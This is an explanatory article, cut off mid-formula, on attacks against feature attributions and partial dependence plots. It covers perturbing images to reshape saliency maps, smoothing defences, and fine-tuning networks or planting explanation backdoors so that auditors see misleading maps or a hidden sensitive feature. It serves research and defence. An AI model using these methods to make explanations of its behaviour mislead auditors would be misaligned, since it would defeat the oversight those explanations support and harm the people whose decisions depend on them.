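# Adversarial manipulation of feature attributions and partial dependence plots

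## What attributions and partial dependence plots measure

Feature attributions and partial dependence plots are two common ways of describing what a trained machine-learning model relies on. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. A partial dependence plot (PDP) describes the model's general behaviour by showing how the average prediction changes as one feature is set to each value in its range. People use these summaries because a large model may have millions of parameters, which nobody can read directly. Both companies and scientists use them. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) cites published plots of how age and cholesterol affect the predicted probability of heart disease, how a wall's properties affect its shear strength, and how aridity affects flood trends.

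Feature attributions and partial dependence plots both summarize a model's behavior, and researchers call them explanations. Software computes them from a trained model and some data, so a person who controls either can often change the explanation while barely changing the predictions. Understanding how requires knowing what each method calculates.

### Models and gradients

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of feature values x = (x1, …, xd) and returns a number, such as the probability that a loan applicant will repay. The number also depends on the model's weights, the internal parameters that training adjusts. A model is differentiable if its output has a well-defined rate of change as the inputs or weights change. Neural networks are differentiable almost everywhere. For decision trees, the rate of change is rarely useful, because their predictions stay constant over a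 range and then jump.

For a differentiable model, the input gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as each feature increases, with the weights held fixed. The weight gradient measures the same rate for each weight, with the input held fixed. To train the model, the developer defines a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, and uses the weight gradient to repeatedly move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

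Automatic differentiation software computes these derivatives exactly from the program that produces the output. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with the function y = ln(x1) + x1·x2 − sin(x2) at x1 = 2, x2 = 5. The computer runs the function forward, recording every elementary step, and gets y = 11.652. It then works backward from the output, multiplying the known derivatives of the steps along each route and adding up the routes for each input. The input x1 affects y through the logarithm, with derivative 1/2, and through the product, with derivative 5, so its total is 5.5. The input x2 affects y through the product, with derivative 2, and through the sine, which contributes −cos(5), or about −0.284, so its total is 1.716.

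One backward pass gives both numbers, and it would give a million the same way. Another method is to change each input slightly, one at a time, and rerun the function. Compared with a single evaluation of a 50-variable test function, Baydin and colleagues found that this method took about 29 times as long and the backward pass took about twice as long.

The backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the input gradient, so any software that can train a network can calculate how to alter the network's input. The software can also differentiate the gradient itself. The resulting second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, which measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. For n inputs the Hessian has n² entries, but Baydin and colleagues note that multiplying it by a chosen vector takes time proportional only to n. This matters when the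 explanation is itself a gradient, because changing it requires second derivatives.

### Feature attributions

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, evaluated at the input being explained. For an image, the features are pixels, and a picture of their scores is called a saliency map. A gradient can mislead because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The prediction rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, so the feature matters, but the curve has flattened by x = 1 and the gradient there is only 0.034.

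Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging gradients along a path. The analyst picks a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line).

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), and in the example just given the feature's score is the full 0.993. The drawback is that the scores now depend on the baseline, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. For f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), each feature scores 1/2 from the baseline (0, 0). From the baseline (1, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1, because x1 does not change along the path. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid, each relative to its own baseline.

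LIME and SHAP don't need gradients, only the ability to run the model. LIME makes many copies of the input with some features masked or replaced, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to those predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, which here are the features. It starts from a reference input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the prediction when it is switched, and its score is the average contribution over all possible orders. For x1·x2 at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), the first feature switched adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each scores 1/2. The software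 usually averages over many reference inputs, which are the rows of a dataset called the reference data. This need not be the data that trained the model. An exact calculation takes on the order of 2^d evaluations for d features, so KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, samples the combinations of features.

Both methods run the model on inputs that nobody has observed. The SHAP calculation above uses f(1, 0) and f(0, 1), but neither point can occur if x1 and x2 are always equal in real data. The extrapolation region consists of combinations of feature values that real data rarely or never contain, and training does little to constrain what a model predicts there.

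### Partial dependence plots, ICE curves and ALE

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the PDP in 2001. To find the height of the curve at a value z, the software takes every row of the reference data, overwrites the feature of interest with z, leaves the row's other features alone, and averages the resulting predictions:

PD(z) = (1/N) Σ f(z, other features of row i),

where N is the number of rows and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose again that f = x1·x2, and that the reference data have three rows in which x2 equals 1, 2 and 3. The PDP for x1 then comes from this small table.

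| Row | x2 | Prediction with x1 set to 0 | Prediction with x1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (the PDP) | | 0 | 2 |

So PD(0) = 0 and PD(1) = 2. In general PD(z) = 2z, a straight line whose slope is the mean of x2. The rows' original x1 values do not affect the curve. If the third row had x2 = −3 instead of 3, the mean would be zero and the curve would be flat, even though the model would be the same.

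SHAP and PDPs use some of the same synthetic rows when SHAP fills in missing features from the reference data independently of the known ones, as KernelSHAP does by default. In that case, the average prediction with only one feature fixed at its actual value equals that feature's PDP at that value. The model's behavior in the extrapolation region can therefore affect both methods.

Because a PDP is an average, it can hide differences between rows. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In the three-row example, the ICE curves are z, 2z and 3z, and the PDP is their average. The paper also simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rises with x2 when x3 is zero or more and falls just as steeply when x3 is negative. A boosted-tree model fitted to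 these data had a nearly flat PDP for x2, but its ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group. A flat PDP may therefore mean that the model does not use the feature, or that it uses the feature heavily but in opposite directions for different rows.

Extrapolation is a separate problem, and ICE curves do not remove it, since they come from the same overwritten rows. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, generated 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1 and fitted a regression tree to the response x1 + x2². Near x1 = 0.2, the data contain only small values of x2, but the PDP averages predictions over all the values of x2, including large ones. The tree's predictions for small x1 and large x2 were far too high, and so was the PDP near x1 = 0.2.

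Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), estimates a feature's effect at each value using only rows with nearby values. It divides the feature's range into bins. For each row in a bin, it computes the prediction at the bin's upper edge minus the prediction at its lower edge, keeping the row's other features unchanged. It then averages these differences within each bin, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

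The three-row example shows how ALE differs from a PDP. Suppose the rows have x1 values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so that x1 and x2 rise together. With bin edges at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, each bin holds one row, and the differences are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Before the final shift, the ALE curve bends upward, with values of 0, 1/3, 1 and 2 at the bin edges, while the PDP is a straight line with values of 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2.

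PDPs and ALE plots measure different quantities, and which is right depends on the purpose. When Apley repeated the experiment 50 times with noisy data and neural networks, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects every time, while many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful. But the response in that experiment was a sum of separate effects. When the response is the product of two correlated features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the PDP is flat at zero and the ALE curve is a parabola, and Apley considers it unclear which is more meaningful.

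### Model, data and method

An explanation method computes each of these explanations from a model and some data. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write g(f, x) for the explanation of model f's prediction at input x, and g(f, X) for an explanation computed over a dataset X. An attacker can change the model f, the data, or the method g.

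Even ordinary choices, with no attack in view, can move an explanation a long way. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, demonstrated this for all three ingredients:

- **Model.** A linear regression and a random forest, trained on the same diabetes data, agreed on 94% of their predictions. At a point where they agreed, their SHAP attributions still differed.
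- **Data.** In a toy dataset with two population groups, switching the reference data from one group to everybody moved nearly all the credit from one feature to the other. The model and the input stayed fixed.
- **Method.** Four attribution algorithms, applied to the same person and the same model of income, gave visibly different scores.

Sarpong and Commey object that disagreement between methods with different baselines or different ways of removing a feature reflects those choices and reveals little about the model. This is a fair point about measurement. Bordt and colleagues agree that the methods measure different things, but they see this as the problem, because whoever picks the method can choose among several defensible explanations.

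An attack on an explanation changes the explanation while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same, unlike the better-known adversarial examples, which change an input slightly to make the prediction wrong. If the attacker makes a small change to the input, from x to x′, then f(x′) ≈ f(x), but g(f, x′) is very different from g(f, x). If the attacker changes the model instead, the new model must give nearly the same predictions as the old one on the data that anyone is likely to check. If the attacker changes only the reference data behind a PDP, the model's predictions for real people do not change at all. This manipulation is harder to notice than a wrong prediction, which will eventually conflict with a known outcome, because there is no known correct explanation to compare against.

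The attack loss measures how far the present explanation is from the one the attacker wants, and the attacker can reduce it much as training reduces a model's loss. If every step of the calculation is differentiable, automatic differentiation gives the gradient of the attack loss with respect to whatever the attacker controls, whether pixels, weights or rows of data, and the attacker can use gradient descent. In the three-row example, lowering any one x2 value by 0.3 lowers PD(1) by 0.1. If some step is not differentiable, the attacker has to search by trial and error or build the deception in by design.

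### The developer, the auditor and the people affected

Most of this research concerns a developer, an auditor, and the people affected by a model's decisions. The developer builds the model and uses or sells it to make decisions such as who gets a loan. The auditor, perhaps a regulator or a hired expert, examines the system on behalf of others.

The developer has full access to the system and normally produces the explanations. A person affected by a decision sees only that decision and perhaps one explanation of it. The auditor's access varies. At the minimum that Bordt and colleagues consider workable, the auditor can submit hypothetical cases and receive a decision and an explanation for each, but the developer computes both in private. At most, the auditor also has the source code and the training data.

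Whether this inequality matters depends on what the parties want. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it has good reason to provide explanations that help them find the detector's mistakes. A bank that has refused a loan has different incentives, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal. If the bank's model discriminates, the bank would rather show an attribution in which income matters and ethnicity does not. Using explanations to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Concern for its reputation might restrain a developer, but Bordt and colleagues observe that this works only when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and the recipient can test what the developer supplies. A loan applicant usually deals with the bank only once and cannot test the explanation.

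Bordt and colleagues write about explanations of single decisions, but the same conflict arises when a developer gives an auditor a PDP computed on reference data the developer chose. The attacker can also be someone who only submits an image to a classifier. That person controls neither the weights nor the reference data but can change the pixels.

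## Altering a saliency map by changing the input image

The earliest attacks on saliency maps required the attacker to have a copy of the network, because they used its gradients to decide which pixels to alter. More recent attacks work without a copy.

### Pushing the map away from its original shape

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small change to an image that alters its saliency map the most. Write g(x) for the map of image x, and δ for the change added to the pixels. The attacker tries to

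maximise D(g(x), g(x + δ)), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i and the same predicted class for x + δ as for x.

D measures how different the two maps are, and the paper defines it in three ways. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, because viewers often look there. The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region the attacker picks.

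The search itself is simple. The software computes the gradient of D with respect to the pixels, then moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount α, using only the sign of its gradient:

x_new = x_old + α · sign(∇D).

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the software pulls it back to that limit. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps with α = 0.5, and their main examples use ε = 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. At the end, the attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those the model still assigns to the original class.

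They tried this on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using a small classifier called SqueezeNet. They also trained their own network on CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels wide. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. They rescaled every map to sum to one, so an attack could not succeed just by making all the scores larger.

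In one example, the network correctly classifies a photograph of a trailer truck. After a targeted attack, it still classifies the photograph correctly, but the saliency map now highlights a cloud above the truck. Across the 512 photographs, the predicted labels did not change and the network's confidence changed little.

When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced the overlap much further. But the noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the map, so a low overlap between top pixels can exaggerate how different two maps look. The mass-centre attack visibly moved that shape. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, plausibly because it averages gradients from many points.

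Other papers adopted the attack as a standard test. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), for example, applied it to integrated gradients. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) reported that when ordinary networks were attacked, about 39% of the top features for clothing images remained among the top features, compared with about 54% for traffic signs.

### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

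Ghorbani and colleagues could move attention to a region, but they did not dictate the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did. Their attacker picks a target map t and looks for an altered image x′ that minimises the attack loss

L = ‖g(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term shrinks as the map approaches the target. The second term keeps the network's scores for every class close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker lowers L by gradient descent on the pixels, and after each step resets any pixel that has left the valid brightness range. Other researchers later adapted this loss to partial dependence plots, altering the reference data instead of an image.

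For the gradient-based experiments on ImageNet, the two terms had weights of 10¹¹ and 10⁶. The first weight is so large because a map of 224 × 224 pixels that sums to one has an average score of only 0.00002, and squaring the differences makes them even smaller.

The main experiment tested each attribution method on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images, using VGG-16, a common image classifier. The target for each image was the real map of another randomly chosen image. In the paper's main illustration, a photograph of a dog ends up with the map of a cat. In another illustration, the target is a picture of a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated, and the words appear in the map.

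Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six methods:

- the plain gradient
- the gradient multiplied by the input
- integrated gradients
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data.

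For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals, as measured by mean squared error, correlation and the structural similarity index. The network assigned every altered image the same class as the original, and the median change in its output vector was about 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks and also worked on CIFAR-10.

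### Why the attacker needs a smoothed copy of the network

Both attacks follow the gradient of a quantity computed from the map. The plain gradient map is already a first derivative, so this gradient involves the Hessian. If g is the plain gradient and H the Hessian, the gradient of ‖g(x′) − t‖² is 2H(g(x′) − t). The attacker can compute this product with little computation and without building the full Hessian, which would have about 23 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour image (150,528 numbers).

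However, H is usually zero, because most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Its slope is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive, so a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into many small regions, and the output has a fixed gradient within each one. The Hessian is therefore zero inside each region and undefined on the borders. The attacker knows that the map will change on the other side of a border, but can't use the second derivatives to find the border.

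Both research groups solved this by replacing ReLU with a smooth function called softplus during the attack:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)).

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharp the rise is. The second derivative is β/4 at z = 0 and falls toward 0 on either side, so a unit that is close to switching on or off now contributes to the Hessian. The gap between softplus and ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals ln(2)/β, or about 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.007 for β = 100.

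Increasing β makes the copy match the real network more closely but reduces the distance from which the attacker can detect borders. Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during most attacks, which gave slightly better results than a fixed value. They did not use this schedule for LRP, because its rules do not explicitly use the second derivative of the ReLU. They then fed the finished images to the original ReLU network, which produced all the results above.

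### How the gradient turns while the output stays still

A network with only two inputs can show the effect. The function f(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) returns the larger of x1 and x2. At the point (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01 and locally depends only on x1, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01), the output is still 1.01 but locally depends only on x2, so the gradient is (0, 1). The two points are about 0.014 apart and give the same output, but the attribution switches entirely from x1 to x2.

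A contour is a line along which the output stays constant. Here the contour for 1.01 has a square corner at (1.01, 1.01). The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so it turns 90 degrees as the input moves around the corner. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner, and a smaller β makes the curve gentler. The two points still have the same output, by symmetry.

| Activation | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) |
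|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

The same thing happens in any smooth network with high curvature. For a small step δ, the output changes by about ∇f·δ + ½δ·Hδ, while the gradient changes by about Hδ. If the attacker steps at right angles to the gradient, ∇f·δ is zero and the output changes by only about ½δ·Hδ. Halving the step then cuts the change in the output to a quarter, but the change in the gradient only to half. Small steps therefore favour the attacker, provided H is large enough for Hδ to matter.

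For instance, with β = 100, the gradient at (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). A step of length 0.01 in the direction (−1, 1) changes the gradient to about (0.20, 0.80) but raises the output by only 0.0023.

An image offers far more room than this example, because all but one of its 150,528 independent directions can be at right angles to the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that high dimension makes maps fragile. Their simplest model passes a single weighted sum through a nonlinear function, q(w·x). Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign alters every gradient score by the same proportion, which grows with the number of pixels. A map normalized to sum to one would therefore not change. The argument explains why the gradient's length is fragile, but changing the map's shape takes at least two units whose weights point in different directions, as in the example above.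 The CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb than the ImageNet maps, which fits the idea that dimension matters, although the two networks also differed.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned the curvature argument into a bound. Let n(x) be the gradient rescaled to length one, and let x and x′ be two nearby images on the same contour of a softplus network. Then

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d ≤ βC · d,

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the contour in that neighbourhood and d is the length of the shortest route from x to x′ along the contour. C depends on the network's weights and on how small the gradient gets nearby.

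The proof first shows that the Hessian of a softplus network is no larger than β times a constant. The contour's curvature is the Hessian, restricted to directions along the contour, divided by the gradient's length, so it has a similar limit. Adding up the turning along the route between the images gives the result. This route follows the contour and can be longer than the straight line between them (0.02 against 0.014 in the ReLU example), so images that look alike may still be far apart along the contour.

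The bound limits how much an attacker can change the map, but it does not show that an attack exists. C includes a product of the sizes of all the layers' weights, which may be very large in a deep network, and as β grows and the activation function approaches ReLU, the bound stops limiting the change. The experiments provide the evidence that real maps can be manipulated.

Sarpong and Commey summarise both papers in a general result that goes further than either. It covers Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network, although neither paper attacked that method. They also state that the change in the map "can be made arbitrarily large". Both experiments rescaled their maps to sum to one, and two such maps with no negative scores can differ by at most 2 in total. An attacker can choose almost any shape for the map, but that does not make the change arbitrarily large.

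The result also attributes the attacks to the piecewise-linear geometry of ReLU networks. This geometry explains why a plain gradient jumps at the border between two linear regions. But the gradient is constant within each region, so an attacker can't use it to find the borders, and both groups had to smooth the network before they could search.

### Smoothing as a defence

Since the bound is proportional to β, a defender can lower it by computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus activations with a small β, around 1. The predictions still come from the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues call this β-smoothing and found that it recovered the original maps from manipulated images.

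An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still attack the smoothed map directly, but this is harder. In 100 such attempts with β = 0.8, the manipulated maps generally resembled their targets less than they did without smoothing, and the changes to the images were equally or slightly more visible.

SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Near the corner in the two-input example, about half the copies would give (1, 0) and half (0, 1), so the average is close to (0.5, 0.5) on both sides. For a network with a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over suitable noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks the two methods gave similar protection, but SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 passes through the network while β-smoothing needs one. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) extends the analysis of SmoothGrad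 to arbitrary networks and finds that the limit on how fast the map can change falls with the square of the noise level.

The drawback of smoothing is that the map now describes a slightly different function. At the point (2, 1), far from the corner, a small change in x2 has no effect on the ReLU network's output, and the true gradient is (1, 0). With β = 1 the smoothed gradient is (0.73, 0.27), which wrongly shows x2 as having some influence at that point. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by penalising curvature during training, so that the network itself becomes smoother.

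### Attacks that do not use gradients

An attacker who sends images to an online service normally has no access to its gradients. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the attacker can instead use the service's outputs to estimate how to change the image. Their method, AttaXAI, makes many copies of the image with random noise added, gets the service's prediction and map for each, and scores each copy with a loss like that of Dombrowski and colleagues. It then shifts the image towards the noise that scored well and repeats. They used 100 pairs of images for each network and attribution method, with up to 50,000 queries per pair, and report that the attack reproduced chosen target maps for five attribution methods. A service could detect or charge for that many queries.

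Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the search. Their attacker needs only the service's predictions and maps, together with a stock of other images. Suppose the service classifies a photograph as a dog, with cat as its second choice. The attacker takes the image that the service classifies as a cat with the most confidence, asks for its map, and finds the positions that contributed most to "cat". At those positions only, the attacker blends in a little of the cat image:

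new value = (1 − α) · original value + α · cat value.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network like VGG-16) and ViT-B16 (a transformer). They varied the blending weight α from 0.03 to 0.15 and the share of positively scored positions from 1% to 80%, and compared the attack with random noise at matching settings. The table gives their results for α = 0.03 and 20% of positions. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences as a percentage of the original map's total.

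| Network and method | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.47 points | 0.62 points |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 52.1% | 45.6% | 1.41 points | 0.62 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 points | 0.62 points |
| ViT-B16, plain gradient | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.93 points | 0.29 points |
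| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 49.1% | 17.8% | 1.50 points | 0.29 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 points | 0.29 points |

The attack changed the transformer's maps much more than noise did, while the model's confidence changed little. On ResNet-18, the attack had only a small advantage over noise, and when only 1% of positions were altered, noise changed the integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did.

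At equal settings, the attack also disturbs the predictions more than noise does, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Noise with α = 0.12 on 5% of positions changed ResNet-18's integrated-gradients map by 62.3% and its confidence by 1.44 points. The attack in the table changed the map by 52.1% for almost the same change in confidence. The heavier noise may be easier to see, but these figures make it doubtful that the borrowed cat features cause the disruption.

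Pesce and colleagues describe earlier attacks as requiring access to the model, but this overlooks AttaXAI, which does not. Pesce and colleagues' attack is faster because it alters the image once and needs no repeated queries about it, but the attacker cannot choose what the resulting map will look like.

### Whether the network or the attribution method is at fault

Researchers often use these attacks to rank attribution methods, treating a method as unreliable if its maps change easily. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such tests ignore how much the network's output has changed. Two images may look the same to a person and receive the same label, while the network gives them quite different scores. If so, the maps ought to differ, and researchers who rely on the test fault the attribution method for a weakness of the network. In one of the paper's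 examples, the network misclassified about half of the images produced by adding uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06.

Kiourti and colleagues instead count two images as similar only if they are close together and their logits (the network's raw scores) for the predicted class differ by at most a set amount. They measure a method's robustness by the average distance between the original image's map and the maps of similar images. They train a separate image generator for each original to produce those similar images.

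They tested the measure on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, training one good and one poor network for each. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An existing measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked integrated gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, for all three datasets. A measure that isolates the attribution method should produce consistent rankings like these, but the rankings could still be wrong.

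The objection applies to the random-noise results of Ghorbani and colleagues, who required only that the label stay the same, although they report little change in confidence. It applies poorly to the results of Dombrowski and colleagues, because their loss penalises any change in the output, and they kept the logits nearly constant in their tests on other networks.

Kiourti and colleagues are more permissive, letting the logit differ from its original value by as much as 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148. The generator's training formula, as printed, also penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than the set amount, which pushes their outputs away from the original.

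Ghorbani and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2017 that the saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. In the two-input example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct gradients. That the network is fragile matters for choosing a remedy, but it does not help a doctor who receives the manipulated map. The doctor wants to know what the network relied on in this scan, and a correct gradient at an altered image can still mislead.

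Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, meaning how well a method's scores predict the change in output when features are removed from the image. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method they tested but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients was less robust and had higher fidelity. They suggest there may be a trade-off between robustness and fidelity, which would be consistent with smoothing giving credit to x2 at a point where the network ignores it.

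## Retraining a network to give misleading attributions

An attacker who can only submit images has to alter each one separately to produce a misleading map. A developer can instead change the network's weights, which can produce misleading attributions even for inputs the developer has never seen, including any that an auditor supplies.

### Adding the attributions to the training loss

The developer takes a finished network and trains it a little longer, a step known as fine-tuning. Ordinary training lowers only the prediction loss. The developer adds an attack loss, averaged over many training examples:

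total loss = prediction loss + λ × attack loss.

The first term keeps the predictions accurate, the second moves the attributions towards what the developer wants, and λ sets the balance.

Each training step needs the gradient of this total with respect to the weights. If the attribution is the input gradient ∂f/∂x, this step requires the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂w∂x, which measures how ∂f/∂x changes with a weight w. The software computes it by treating the backward pass that produced the attribution as part of the calculation, then backpropagating through the entire calculation.

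This mixed derivative is nonzero in a ReLU network, even though the input Hessian is zero. Take one unit with one input, f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), where w·x is positive. The input gradient is v·w. A slight change in x doesn't affect this gradient, which is why the attacker who altered images needed a smoothed copy of the network. But changing w alters the gradient at the rate v, and changing v alters it at the rate w, so the developer can fine-tune an ordinary ReLU network without smoothing it.

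Computing the extra derivatives slows training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, say that training with comparable penalties takes about four times as long as normal training, and they consider this a serious obstacle for large models. The extra time matters less to an attacker, who only has to fine-tune the model.

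### Misleading saliency maps from ImageNet classifiers

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three standard ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) with an attack loss that included either Grad-CAM or LRP, computed at a late layer. They tried three versions of what they call passive fooling, which makes the map uninformative. Location fooling moves the map towards a fixed mask that covers only the outer frame of the image. Top-k and centre-mass fooling have the same aims as the top-k and mass-centre attacks that Ghorbani and colleagues used on single images.

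They tested 10,000 validation images and counted an image as a success if its attack loss fell within a set range. They chose the ranges by looking at maps from different stages of fine-tuning, so the success rates depend partly on their judgement. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the method it was trained on, and the largest fall in accuracy among the three versions.

| Network and method | Location | Top-k | Centre-mass | Largest fall in accuracy |
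|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, LRP | 87.5% | 96.3% | 99.9% | 2.0 points |
| VGG19, Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 1.8 points |
| ResNet50, LRP | 83.2% | 61.5% | 63.3% | 3.1 points |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 99.9% | 67.3% | 1.9 points |
| DenseNet121, LRP | 26.6% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 2.1 points |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 98.3% | 72.7% | 2.0 points |

The original accuracies were between 72% and 76%. An auditor who has never seen the original network would have no reason to be suspicious of an accuracy two or three points lower.

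In active fooling, the map highlights the wrong object. Heo and colleagues built composite images that contained both African elephants and fire engines, and trained each network to swap the maps for the two classes. They used 1,100 composites for training and 200 for testing. On VGG19, the attack through LRP succeeded about 95% of the time for both classes, but the attack through Grad-CAM succeeded 70% of the time for fire engines and 1% for elephants. On ResNet50, the attack succeeded more often through Grad-CAM (76% for elephants and 87.5% for fire engines) than through LRP (about a third of the time). On DenseNet121, the swap almost never met the threshold for success.

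Heo and colleagues also report that fooling one method fools others, but the effect was uneven in their results. Location fooling through LRP also fooled the plain gradient map at the same late layer in 67% to 88% of images, while the rate for Grad-CAM ranged from under 1% on VGG19 to 42% on ResNet50. Location fooling through Grad-CAM fooled LRP in at most 6% of images. An auditor who computes several kinds of map may therefore notice that they disagree, unless the developer has included all of them in the attack loss.

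The new map would be correct if fine-tuning had made the network rely on different pixels. Heo and colleagues checked this for one case, DenseNet121 after top-k fooling through Grad-CAM. They disturbed each image's pixels in order of importance and measured the effect on the prediction. Using the original map's order damaged the original and manipulated networks' predictions about equally, while using the manipulated map's order did less damage than a random order. So in this case at least, the network still relied on much the same parts of the image, and the new map was wrong.

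Adding random noise to the weights did not expose or undo the manipulation, and a network trained to resist adversarial examples could still be manipulated. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Making VGG19 produce a convincing false SmoothGrad map meant losing around 10 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses).

Other researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of explanation. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes altering feature visualizations, which are synthetic pictures that show what a single unit in a network responds to. In one example, a ResNet-50 was altered so that the picture for its "wolf spider" output looked more like a Dalmatian.

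*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed that a developer can also train a network so that its explanations change only when the input contains a particular mark, called a trigger. Explanations of ordinary inputs look normal, so an auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find the manipulation by testing examples.

### Hiding a sensitive feature

The term "fairwashing" comes from *Fairwashing* (2019), which presents a way to search for simple rule lists that imitate a model's decisions while scoring well on fairness. That approach leaves the model alone. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, retrained the model itself, so that standard attribution methods would rank a sensitive feature such as gender or race as unimportant. If L is the usual prediction loss, n the number of training rows and j the sensitive feature, they minimised

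L + (α/n) · Σ |∂L/∂x_ij|,

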